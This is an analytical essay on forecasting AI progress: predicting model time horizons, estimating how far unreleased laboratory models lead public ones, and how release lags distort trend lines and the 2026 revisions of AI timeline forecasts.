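Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and came out 73 days before Opus 4.6. The prediction for Opus 4.6 is therefore 7.2 hours. The same calculation works for the other two models, starting from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6:

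| Model | Estimate from other tests | Estimate from predecessor | METR's measurement, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.25 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.8 hours (3.2–14.3) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 16.6 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

A single multiplication predicted the results about as well as the benchmark regressions. Both methods gave estimates that were too low for Opus 4.6 and too high for Codex, so neither predicted that Opus would have twice Codex's horizon. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus specifically for long autonomous work, which would not show up in a general capability score or an industry-wide trend. All the estimates fall within METR's intervals, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the upper end of one interval is twelve times the lower end.

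Trends get less reliable the further one extends them. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra published forecasts for the whole year. Within weeks, she felt that her predictions for software engineering were much too conservative.

Forecasting errors are largest when the trend changes. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecast using the old rate would have been less than 3 points too low after four months but 16 points too low after two years. Forecasting only one model generation ahead reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini, which came out only three months earlier, and that gain would have taken a year at the old rate.

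Forecasters can't always tell which trend to extend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's collection of posts begun in 2024, argues that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. A forecaster who applied the industry's rate to Claude models in early 2025 would have expected too much of them, and one who extended Anthropic's own record at the end of that year would have expected too little.

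The choice of predecessor matters as well. Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above that line, which would have reached the same score about five months later. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only one point above the line, and weaker than Mythos Preview. Mythos was a new and more capable class of model, so a forecaster who knew the next release's date but not its class would have been misled.

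The trend in pretraining loss changed even more sharply. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefits of two years of research at once. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not an established finding. If it is right, the old trend underestimated the next model's improvement, but the new trend will overestimate improvement once the backlog of research runs out.

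### Is an upper bound ever justified?

These methods can support a range of estimates for a familiar skill. If a known developer is about to release a model of a known class, and earlier models could already do the task to some extent, a reasonable first guess for the new model's time horizon is between half and twice the central estimate. The largest error in the table is a factor of about 1.7. However, three models are a short record, and the range should be wider for a new class of model or a new training method.

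None of these methods can show that a new ability is absent. If every earlier model scored zero on a task, the data are equally consistent with success in the next generation or five generations from now. If nobody has written a test for the ability, there are no scores to extrapolate from. General scores can also hide very uneven changes. Mythos 5 was only moderately better than Claude Opus 4.8 at fixing software but about ten times as successful at attacking Firefox, and a forecaster who knew only the first comparison would have been unlikely to predict the second.

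An upper bound is justified in a few situations, such as when a system lacks information that no amount of intelligence could replace. A model with no search tool can't recite a document written after its training ended, and no model can guess a random 128-bit password in a reasonable number of tries. These bounds hold only until somebody connects the model to the internet or leaves the password in a file it can read.

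Shared weights can also put an upper bound on what an untested system can do. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so it shouldn't be able to do anything that Mythos 5 can't do with the same tools and computing power. This bound is useful only as far as someone has already established the limits of Mythos 5.

A weaker kind of bound rests on experience with similar models. A small model trained by published methods on a modest budget almost certainly can't run a cyberattack from start to finish, and we can conclude this without testing it because thousands of people have experimented with models like it. The conclusion depends on the training being as ordinary as it looks, which only someone with access to the developer's records can confirm. It also goes out of date as open models improve. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year is a rough measure of how fast the ceiling for a given loss has been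 rising among them.

A bound on a frontier model's capabilities would have to cover whatever its developer does to it next. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. They may be wrong, but nobody could establish that from a loss figure or a benchmark regression.

Even direct testing is becoming less able to set upper limits on what frontier models can do. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a discussion of METR's tasks, one contributor expects that evaluators may soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. METR's result for Mythos Preview was already "at least 16 hours", so an outsider who claims a firm upper limit for an untested model of that class claims to know more than METR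 did after testing.

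## How far ahead of public models are the unreleased ones?

A lead can be a matter of time or of ability. Release lag is the time between a laboratory having a capability internally and the public being able to use it. A lead in capability is how much more the unreleased system can do on a given day. If progress were slow, a laboratory could be six months ahead in time and barely ahead in ability. (The lag of downloadable models behind closed ones is a different gap, since it compares systems that are all public.)

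For most unreleased models, outsiders can't measure either kind of lead. They have to estimate it from finished work that anyone can check, from what laboratories disclose, and from what employees tell reporters. Finished work is by far the most trustworthy evidence, but it comes mostly from mathematics.

### Two mathematical releases

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate.

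Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, without an accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later and described four checks. The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several separately written programs accepted the proof itself. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of those programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. None of these checks required access to the model or trust in Anthropic.

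So an unreleased model could do this with a lot of help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a report that Alpöge spent months working with Claude and guiding it repeatedly. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem and then chose a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. We can't tell from the proof how far either of them would have got alone, how many attempts failed or how much computing it took.

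In August, Anthropic reported an earlier attempt in which an unreleased research version of Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the function's relevant zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. The full proof came 102 days later. The model may have improved in the meantime, or an expert's guidance may have made the difference.

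The announcement date also does little to show when the ability first existed. Alpöge wrote that the announcement's timing was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, so the ability existed by 20 November but may have existed earlier.

OpenAI's results are better evidence of what an unreleased model can do with little help. On 6 October it published mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 papers in 372 groups and reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three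 hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI also published Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. Torres notes that, as of mid-November, nobody had run the strictest checks on many of them. These gaps matter for individual papers, but a few flawed papers would hardly change the assessment of the model's capability.

The number of problems tried is very useful, because it gives a rough success rate. If each group of papers corresponds to one problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000. It also changes the cost. The average of three hours covers only the results, so if a failed attempt took as long as a successful one, each group of papers cost about 32 hours:

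*(4,000 × 3) / 372 ≈ 32*

That is still remarkably cheap for open problems.

A fixed set of problems is better still, because the laboratory can't choose which attempts to count. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge in February. At least five of the proofs were probably correct, but experts found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. With only ten problems, five correct proofs give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the true success rate, so the result shows little more than that the model can sometimes solve such problems.

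Some of a laboratory's apparent lead may come from its computing power rather than its models. OpenAI's most famous result is its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that this solution also came from an unreleased model. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of continuous work by one agent, and very few outsiders could pay for it even if the model were on sale.

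These results show what unreleased models have done, but nobody has published comparable results for public models, so the size of the lead is unknown. One useful test would give the best public model the same 4,000 problems, with one prompt and three hours each, no internet access, and training data that ended before October. If it solved 6% of them, the internal model would be somewhat better, whereas if it solved only ten problems, the lead would be very large. The same test for the Riemann hypothesis would require a mathematician like Alpöge to spend several months on it.

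A lead in mathematics may not extend to other work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers it possible that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't generalise far beyond abstract subjects like maths and coding, and that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is compatible with that possibility, but also with a model that is much better at everything.

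### What the laboratories disclose

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report compares Model 2, an unreleased model the company was already using internally, with Claude Mythos 5, the best model it had released to anyone. Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of Anthropic's own tests, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered this a moderate improvement, smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company said Model 2 had shown no new warning signs, but that it hadn't finished the tests it usually runs before a release.

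This is weaker evidence than a proof, because Anthropic designed the test, ran it and decided to publish the result, and one score can't show how broad a model's abilities are. But the result does compare two models on the same test, which the mathematical releases don't. Anthropic also had little to gain from exaggerating in a report about the dangers of its models.

The score also gives a rough estimate of the lead in time. Under the S-shaped curve of the Epoch Capabilities Index, going from 50.3% to 62.8% takes about 2.4 points of capability if CoBench scores rise with capability as steeply as ARC-AGI scores, and 6.4 points if they rise as gradually as WeirdML scores. At 29 points a year, the recent pace in METR's study of Anthropic, that is one to three months of progress. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how steeply CoBench scores rise, so the true figure could fall outside this range,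 but a lead of a year would be hard to reconcile with these scores.

Some disclosures give dates. For example, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that on 28 August OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced the solution 11 days later, on 8 September. If the search took 88 hours, it must have begun within about a week of the start of training. Presumably OpenAI was further training an existing model. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

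In this case the public learned what the model could do almost as soon as OpenAI did, but still couldn't use it in late November. Laboratories decide separately when to publish a result and when to release the model, so one can happen much sooner than the other.

A few other cases have usable dates:

| Model | First dated evidence | Public availability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Announced on 20 December 2024 | April 2025, in a weaker version | About 4 months |
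| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release in April 2026 | Fable 5, of the same class, on 9 June 2026 | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Results published on 1 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, by 7 October 2026 | Under 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematical model | Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November 2026 | At least 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | In internal use by August 2026 | No release planned | Unknown |

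Most of the gaps in the table are too short, because they start when outsiders first heard of a model or got access to it, and the laboratory had it before then. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten new results from an internal version of Astra. Finding them took about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised the arguments in Lean, so it must have existed for some time before 1 August. The public product may also differ from the version that found the results.

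A model can also have different release lags for different capabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but the lag for ordinary programming ended about two months later, in June, when anyone could use Fable 5, which was as good or better at most things. The lag for writing cyberattacks had lasted more than six months by November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Fable's safeguards still withheld most of this ability.

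Independent measurements come out even later. METR sometimes tests models before their release, but its policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, about a month after the restricted release.

### The anonymous accounts

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. They said that many employees no longer believed this was possible, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

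Mills reports no measurements of the gap and gives no benchmark score, time horizon or date of first use for any unreleased model, so "far more powerful" could describe a model three months ahead or two years ahead. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many had used the models themselves. People worried about a model may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than people who find it slightly disappointing. For public evidence of the models' power, Mills relies on the Riemann proof, OpenAI's mathematics, and security incidents involving unreleased models.

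Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, so the article is good evidence that staff at both companies were arguing about whether to release their best models. Along with its warnings, the article includes Mills's statement that the internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that the internal models are better or indicated how much better they are.

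A public remark from 2025 is more precise, though still vague. Writing about OpenAI's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, one of the company's researchers said that staff at a leading laboratory usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else" (quoted by Willison). But the researcher described that result as brand new and said it had surprised even many people at OpenAI. Employees can therefore be months ahead of the public on average but only days ahead on a specific breakthrough.

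### Converting months into ability

METR's time horizons give a simple way of turning a lead in time into a lead in capability. If horizons double every *d* months and the public is *m* months behind, then:

*internal horizon / public horizon = 2^(m/d)*

With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lag gives a ratio of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. The last column applies this ratio to a public model that has a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task.

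| Lag | Ratio of time horizons | Internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 59 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 86 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 127 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 226 hours |

A six-month lag would thus mean that public models can do a week's work when unreleased ones can do about three weeks' work. Whether this justifies "far more powerful" depends partly on what the model is used for. Someone who wants to hand over a whole project would find the difference large, but someone who uses the model to tidy up emails might not notice it.

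The ratio is sensitive to the doubling time. With the 4.3 months that METR estimated in January, the same six months give a ratio of only 2.6. The ratio would be 8 if a laboratory's internal progress had sped up to one doubling every two months. The calculation also assumes that unreleased models follow the trend of the public ones, and it applies only to the kind of verifiable task that METR uses.

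The lag also grows between releases, because internal work continues while the public model stays the same. If a laboratory releases a model every three months, each two months after its first internal use, the public is two months behind on the day of a release and five months behind just before the next one. The ratio of time horizons rises from 1.5 to 2.6 over those three months and then falls back. An employee and an outsider could therefore give different estimates of the lead and both be right, if they made them in different months.

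### Is the lead growing?

Faster progress widens the lead in capability even if the lag stays the same, as the doubling times show. Withholding releases lengthens the lag. Mills describes a debate about keeping the best models inside the companies permanently and giving outsiders access only through narrower products. Anthropic has already moved in this direction. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

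Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A pause in releases alone would increase unreleased models' lead over public ones by a month every month, while postponing pretraining has the opposite effect because it slows internal progress. If internal training stopped as well, the lead would stay about the same.

Competition pushes companies to release their best models sooner. A company that keeps its best model to itself earns no subscriptions from it and may lose customers to a rival. Anthropic was selling a Mythos-class model to the public within three months of judging that class too disruptive for public release. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, and by 7 October its website already listed GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that the company doesn't plan to hold improvements back for a year. If one laboratory does delay a release,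 the public may still get similar capabilities from another.

An unreleased model may also be a worse product than the public one in some ways. It could be too slow or expensive to offer to millions of people, or developers may have tuned it for research but not yet made it reliable at other tasks. OpenAI said in October that it was working towards releasing its mathematical model, which suggests the work wasn't finished. In that case the lead in mathematics would be real, but ordinary users with early access might be disappointed.

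The evidence best supports a typical release lag of about two to six months for general work such as programming. Two months is close to a minimum, because the Mythos Preview and Astra gaps were about that long and both are counted from a time when the laboratory already had the model. Six months is more of a judgment, because o3 took four months to reach the public, in a weaker form, and had existed for an unknown time before its announcement. Model 2's one published score suggests a lag near the lower end, while Anthropic's pause suggests one near the upper end for the coming months. At METR's current doubling time, a lag of two to six months corresponds to time horizons about 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as those of public models.

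Specialised research models could be further ahead in their own subjects, and the published evidence doesn't set an upper limit on their lead. The lag for cyberattacks is already longer than six months, and it will last as long as the companies' safeguards work.

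## How does the gap change forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters usually plot each model at its public release date, draw a line through the points and extend it. A model that a laboratory had already used for months therefore appears late on the chart. The resulting forecast error depends less on the length of the delay than on whether the delay is changing.

### What a lag does to a trend line

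Let *I(t)* be the capability of the best internal model at time *t*, *P(t)* the capability of the best public one, and *L* the release lag. If the public eventually gets every model unchanged, then:

*P(t) = I(t − L)*

The slope of the public line follows from this:

*public rate = internal rate × (1 − rate of change of L)*

The internal rate is the rate *L* months ago, when the model was new. A constant lag has a rate of change of zero, so it shifts the public line to the right without changing its slope. If the lag grows from three months to six over a year, its rate of change is 0.25, and the public line rises 75% as fast as the internal one.

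| Lag over one year | Public rate, as a share of the internal rate |
|---|---|
| Stays at four months | 100% |
| Grows from three months to six | 75% |
| Shrinks from six months to three | 125% |
| Grows by twelve months, because releases stop | 0% |

For example, METR's latest doubling time for public models is 3.6 months. If the lag had been growing by three months a year, the doubling time inside the laboratories would be 2.7 months. The last row of the table matters because Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models. A chart of its public models will stay flat during the pause, even if its internal models keep improving, and may jump when the pause ends.

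These distortions are smaller when trends are measured over longer periods. If the lag grew from two months to six over one year and internal progress was steady, a trend measured over that year would be a third too slow, but one measured over five years would be only 7% too slow. But forecasters increasingly rely on the last year or two of data, because progress seems to have sped up.

A constant lag can still hide an acceleration for a while. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 points a year after that, roughly the two rates that METR's data suggest for Anthropic. With a four-month lag, public results continue to improve at the old rate until February 2026. By June, eight months after the acceleration began, they are only about 5 points above the old trend. Claude Mythos Preview alone exceeded Anthropic's earlier trend by 5.8 points, so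 a careful forecaster could still attribute the difference to one unusually good release.

The formula is a simplification, since the public sometimes gets a weaker version and releases come in steps. There is some evidence that hidden models make little difference. In METR's study of Anthropic, including them raised the estimated acceleration only slightly. dprkay noticed that two of the hidden models have the same dates on the chart as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. This comparison doesn't show how long the public waited for either model.

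### An argument that pointed the wrong way

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimated when the leading company would "internally develop" a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

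The forecasters were predicting the capabilities of internal models from data on public ones, so they assumed that internal models were 1.2 months ahead, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. This adjustment hardly affected the result, because even a six-month lead is small compared with the uncertainty about how fast models improve. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about 1.5 working months at 80% reliability. The best public model then had a horizon of 15 minutes, which would have to double about ten times. The forecasters' 80% interval for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, so ten doublings could take 25 to 90 months, before counting any help from AI itself.

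The original version of the supplement also said that the gap seemed to have shrunk, and gave this as a reason to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. It put the delay between finishing a model's pretraining and releasing it at a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 and one month for xAI's Grok 3.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the effect goes the other way. If older models waited longer for release, then more time passed between the old models and the new ones than the chart shows, so progress was slower than it looked. The formula gives a rough size for this effect. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Grok 3 in February 2025, so the lag would have shrunk by six months over 23 months, and the public line would have been 26% too steep. An apparent doubling time of 3.5 months would really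 have been 4.4 months.

As titotal notes, a lag that shrinks steadily over the whole period changes the slope of the public line but does not bend it. But if the lag was stable and then began to shrink, the public line would bend upwards even if internal progress was steady. A recent fall in the lag is therefore a reason to distrust an apparent acceleration. The rumours were also weak evidence, because they compared two different companies and GPT-4 probably improved during the seven months between pretraining and release.

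Lifland agreed to remove the argument, and the project's longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, acknowledges that it was flawed. Other corrections changed the forecast far more. With Lifland's estimates, fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median date in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. One programming bug accounted for nine months of that shift. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

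One of titotal's other objections also affects how a forecaster should include a hidden lead. In the faster-than-exponential version of the model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take a finite time:

*4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months*

The time horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Someone who learned of a much better secret model and only raised the starting horizon would therefore still predict the same date. The forecasters reply that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the models already are, so a different starting point should shift the whole curve in time. This seems right if one accepts the curve. A hidden lead of four months would then move every date four months earlier.

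### From public trends to internal evidence

The project rebuilt its model at the end of 2025 and revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Until August it mainly forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. These are the median dates of two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

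| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision relied mostly on evidence from public models. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's revised time horizons and its results for new releases such as Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. The group had heard from company researchers who expected automation even sooner, but gave this little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

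By August the group wanted something better than time horizons, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and thought that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months. It therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

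*5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months*

This gives May 2028. Uplift is an internal quantity, and the evidence for it came partly from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who reported an average uplift of 4. Kokotajlo discounted that heavily because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, and is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would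 exist before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change in their forecasts.

The crucial number in the November update is that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. With a doubled pace and 80% of the acceleration due to AI, as METR estimated, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. (Treating the 80% as a share of the proportional increase gives nearly the same answer, 2^0.8, or 1.74.) The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

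| Overall pace, relative to before | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Resulting speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.1 |

The first and last rows use the ends of METR's range for the overall pace.

Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November was less than 4%. The forecasters therefore kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth between May and November then had to be slower than in the typical fast simulation.

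This step is somewhat suspect because it discards more than 96% of the model's simulations. The small, unusual remainder gives reliable dates only if the model is right about what very fast progress looks like. A surprise this large could also mean that the model was wrong, or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. That range is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the filtered model.

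### Behind schedule and ahead of schedule

The November update puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the same project had reported all year that the world was behind it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

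At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026 would have covered about 14 months of the scenario, putting the world at the scenario's June 2026. If the world were instead five months ahead of the scenario, it would be at the scenario's April 2027. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

The 65–75% figure is an average over many indicators, most of them public, including benchmark scores, time horizons, company revenue and valuations, and computing power. Some of these were well behind the scenario. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, reaching 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. The 1.7 figure, by contrast, is one quantity at one company. A lagging company valuation lowers the average but doesn't affect the speed of Anthropic's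 research.

The average also covers the whole period since April 2025, while the speed-up describes only the current pace. Progress can therefore be behind schedule overall even if it is now faster than planned. If the faster pace continues, the public indicators should begin to catch up after the release lag.

The speed-up from AI was already one of the graded indicators. In February it was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025, which nobody had measured. In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* began to grade public and internal speed-ups separately, but it still relied on the group's own estimates. METR's access to Anthropic then moved this indicator from behind schedule to ahead of it. That change reflects both real acceleration during 2026 and better information, and outsiders can't tell how much each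 contributed.

### Is the November revision justified?

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but changed his mind within weeks. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling experimental computing relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped no more than before. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would be foolish not to give them more computing power for experiments.

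This is a strong objection to attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI labour, but a weaker one to short timelines, because the milestones still arrive sooner if more computing speeds up progress. The cause matters for later progress, because a company can buy only so many chips, whereas a speed-up from AI might lead to further speed-ups.

Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. He calculates that a researcher who worked seven times as fast thanks to AI should prefer losing 98% of their colleagues to losing the AI, and he suspects that few would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's computing to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies only a 1.3-fold speed-up of research labour and about a 1.1-fold speed-up of overall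 progress.

Asking people what they would give up is a better method than asking for a speed-up multiple, because they have to consider a real loss. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant, and the answers leave out whatever it contributed. It came out in December 2025, so the answers are more relevant to the acceleration since late 2025. They also come from a different company, so they make a speed-up of 1.7 at Anthropic less likely without ruling it out.

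Tadepalli also argues that if better internal models were pulling Anthropic and OpenAI away from everyone else, Google DeepMind should be falling behind, yet its latest public Gemini models are competitive again. This counts against a hidden lead that has been compounding for a long time. It is weaker evidence against a recent acceleration, because public models reflect what a company was doing internally months earlier. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind internally.

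Other readers of METR's report accepted part of the revision. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then explode. He separates the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, the labour produces more effective research, and the research produces better models. METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage. They show less about whether extra labour stays useful when computing power limits experiments, and Davidson thinks this limit could still appear later. Tadepalli adds that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else, for instance because data on other kinds of work is hard to collect.

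Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks forecasters should have revised their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same as METR about their internal progress. The usual reason for ignoring such statements is that companies benefit from exaggerating, and METR's assessment was valuable mainly because METR had no such motive. Still, the companies' statements have been more accurate than their motive to exaggerate would suggest.

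### Forecasts that were too slow

That record comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which reviews 18 months of forecasts. Todd found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

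The details mostly suggest that hidden models did not cause these errors, even though company leaders can see those models and superforecasters can't.

In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra soon found her January forecasts too conservative, and in March she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

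Anthropic almost certainly had Opus 4.6 when she made the January forecast. Knowing its result would have helped, because 12 hours in mid-January becomes 38 by the end of the year even if horizons double only every seven months, the long-run rate. But she could have reached a similar figure from public data. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, the two rates that METR had measured lead to quite different places:

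| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 18 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 41 hours |

In November 2026 the longest time horizons were about a working week, close to the faster projection. Cotra had recognised that the recent trend might be faster, but her compromise between the two stayed nearer the slower one. The hidden model explains why her forecast looked wrong after three weeks instead of six months, but not why it was too low. Her revised guess now looks too high, although the comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks. One impressive release can lead a forecaster to revise too far, especially when its measured horizon is so uncertain.

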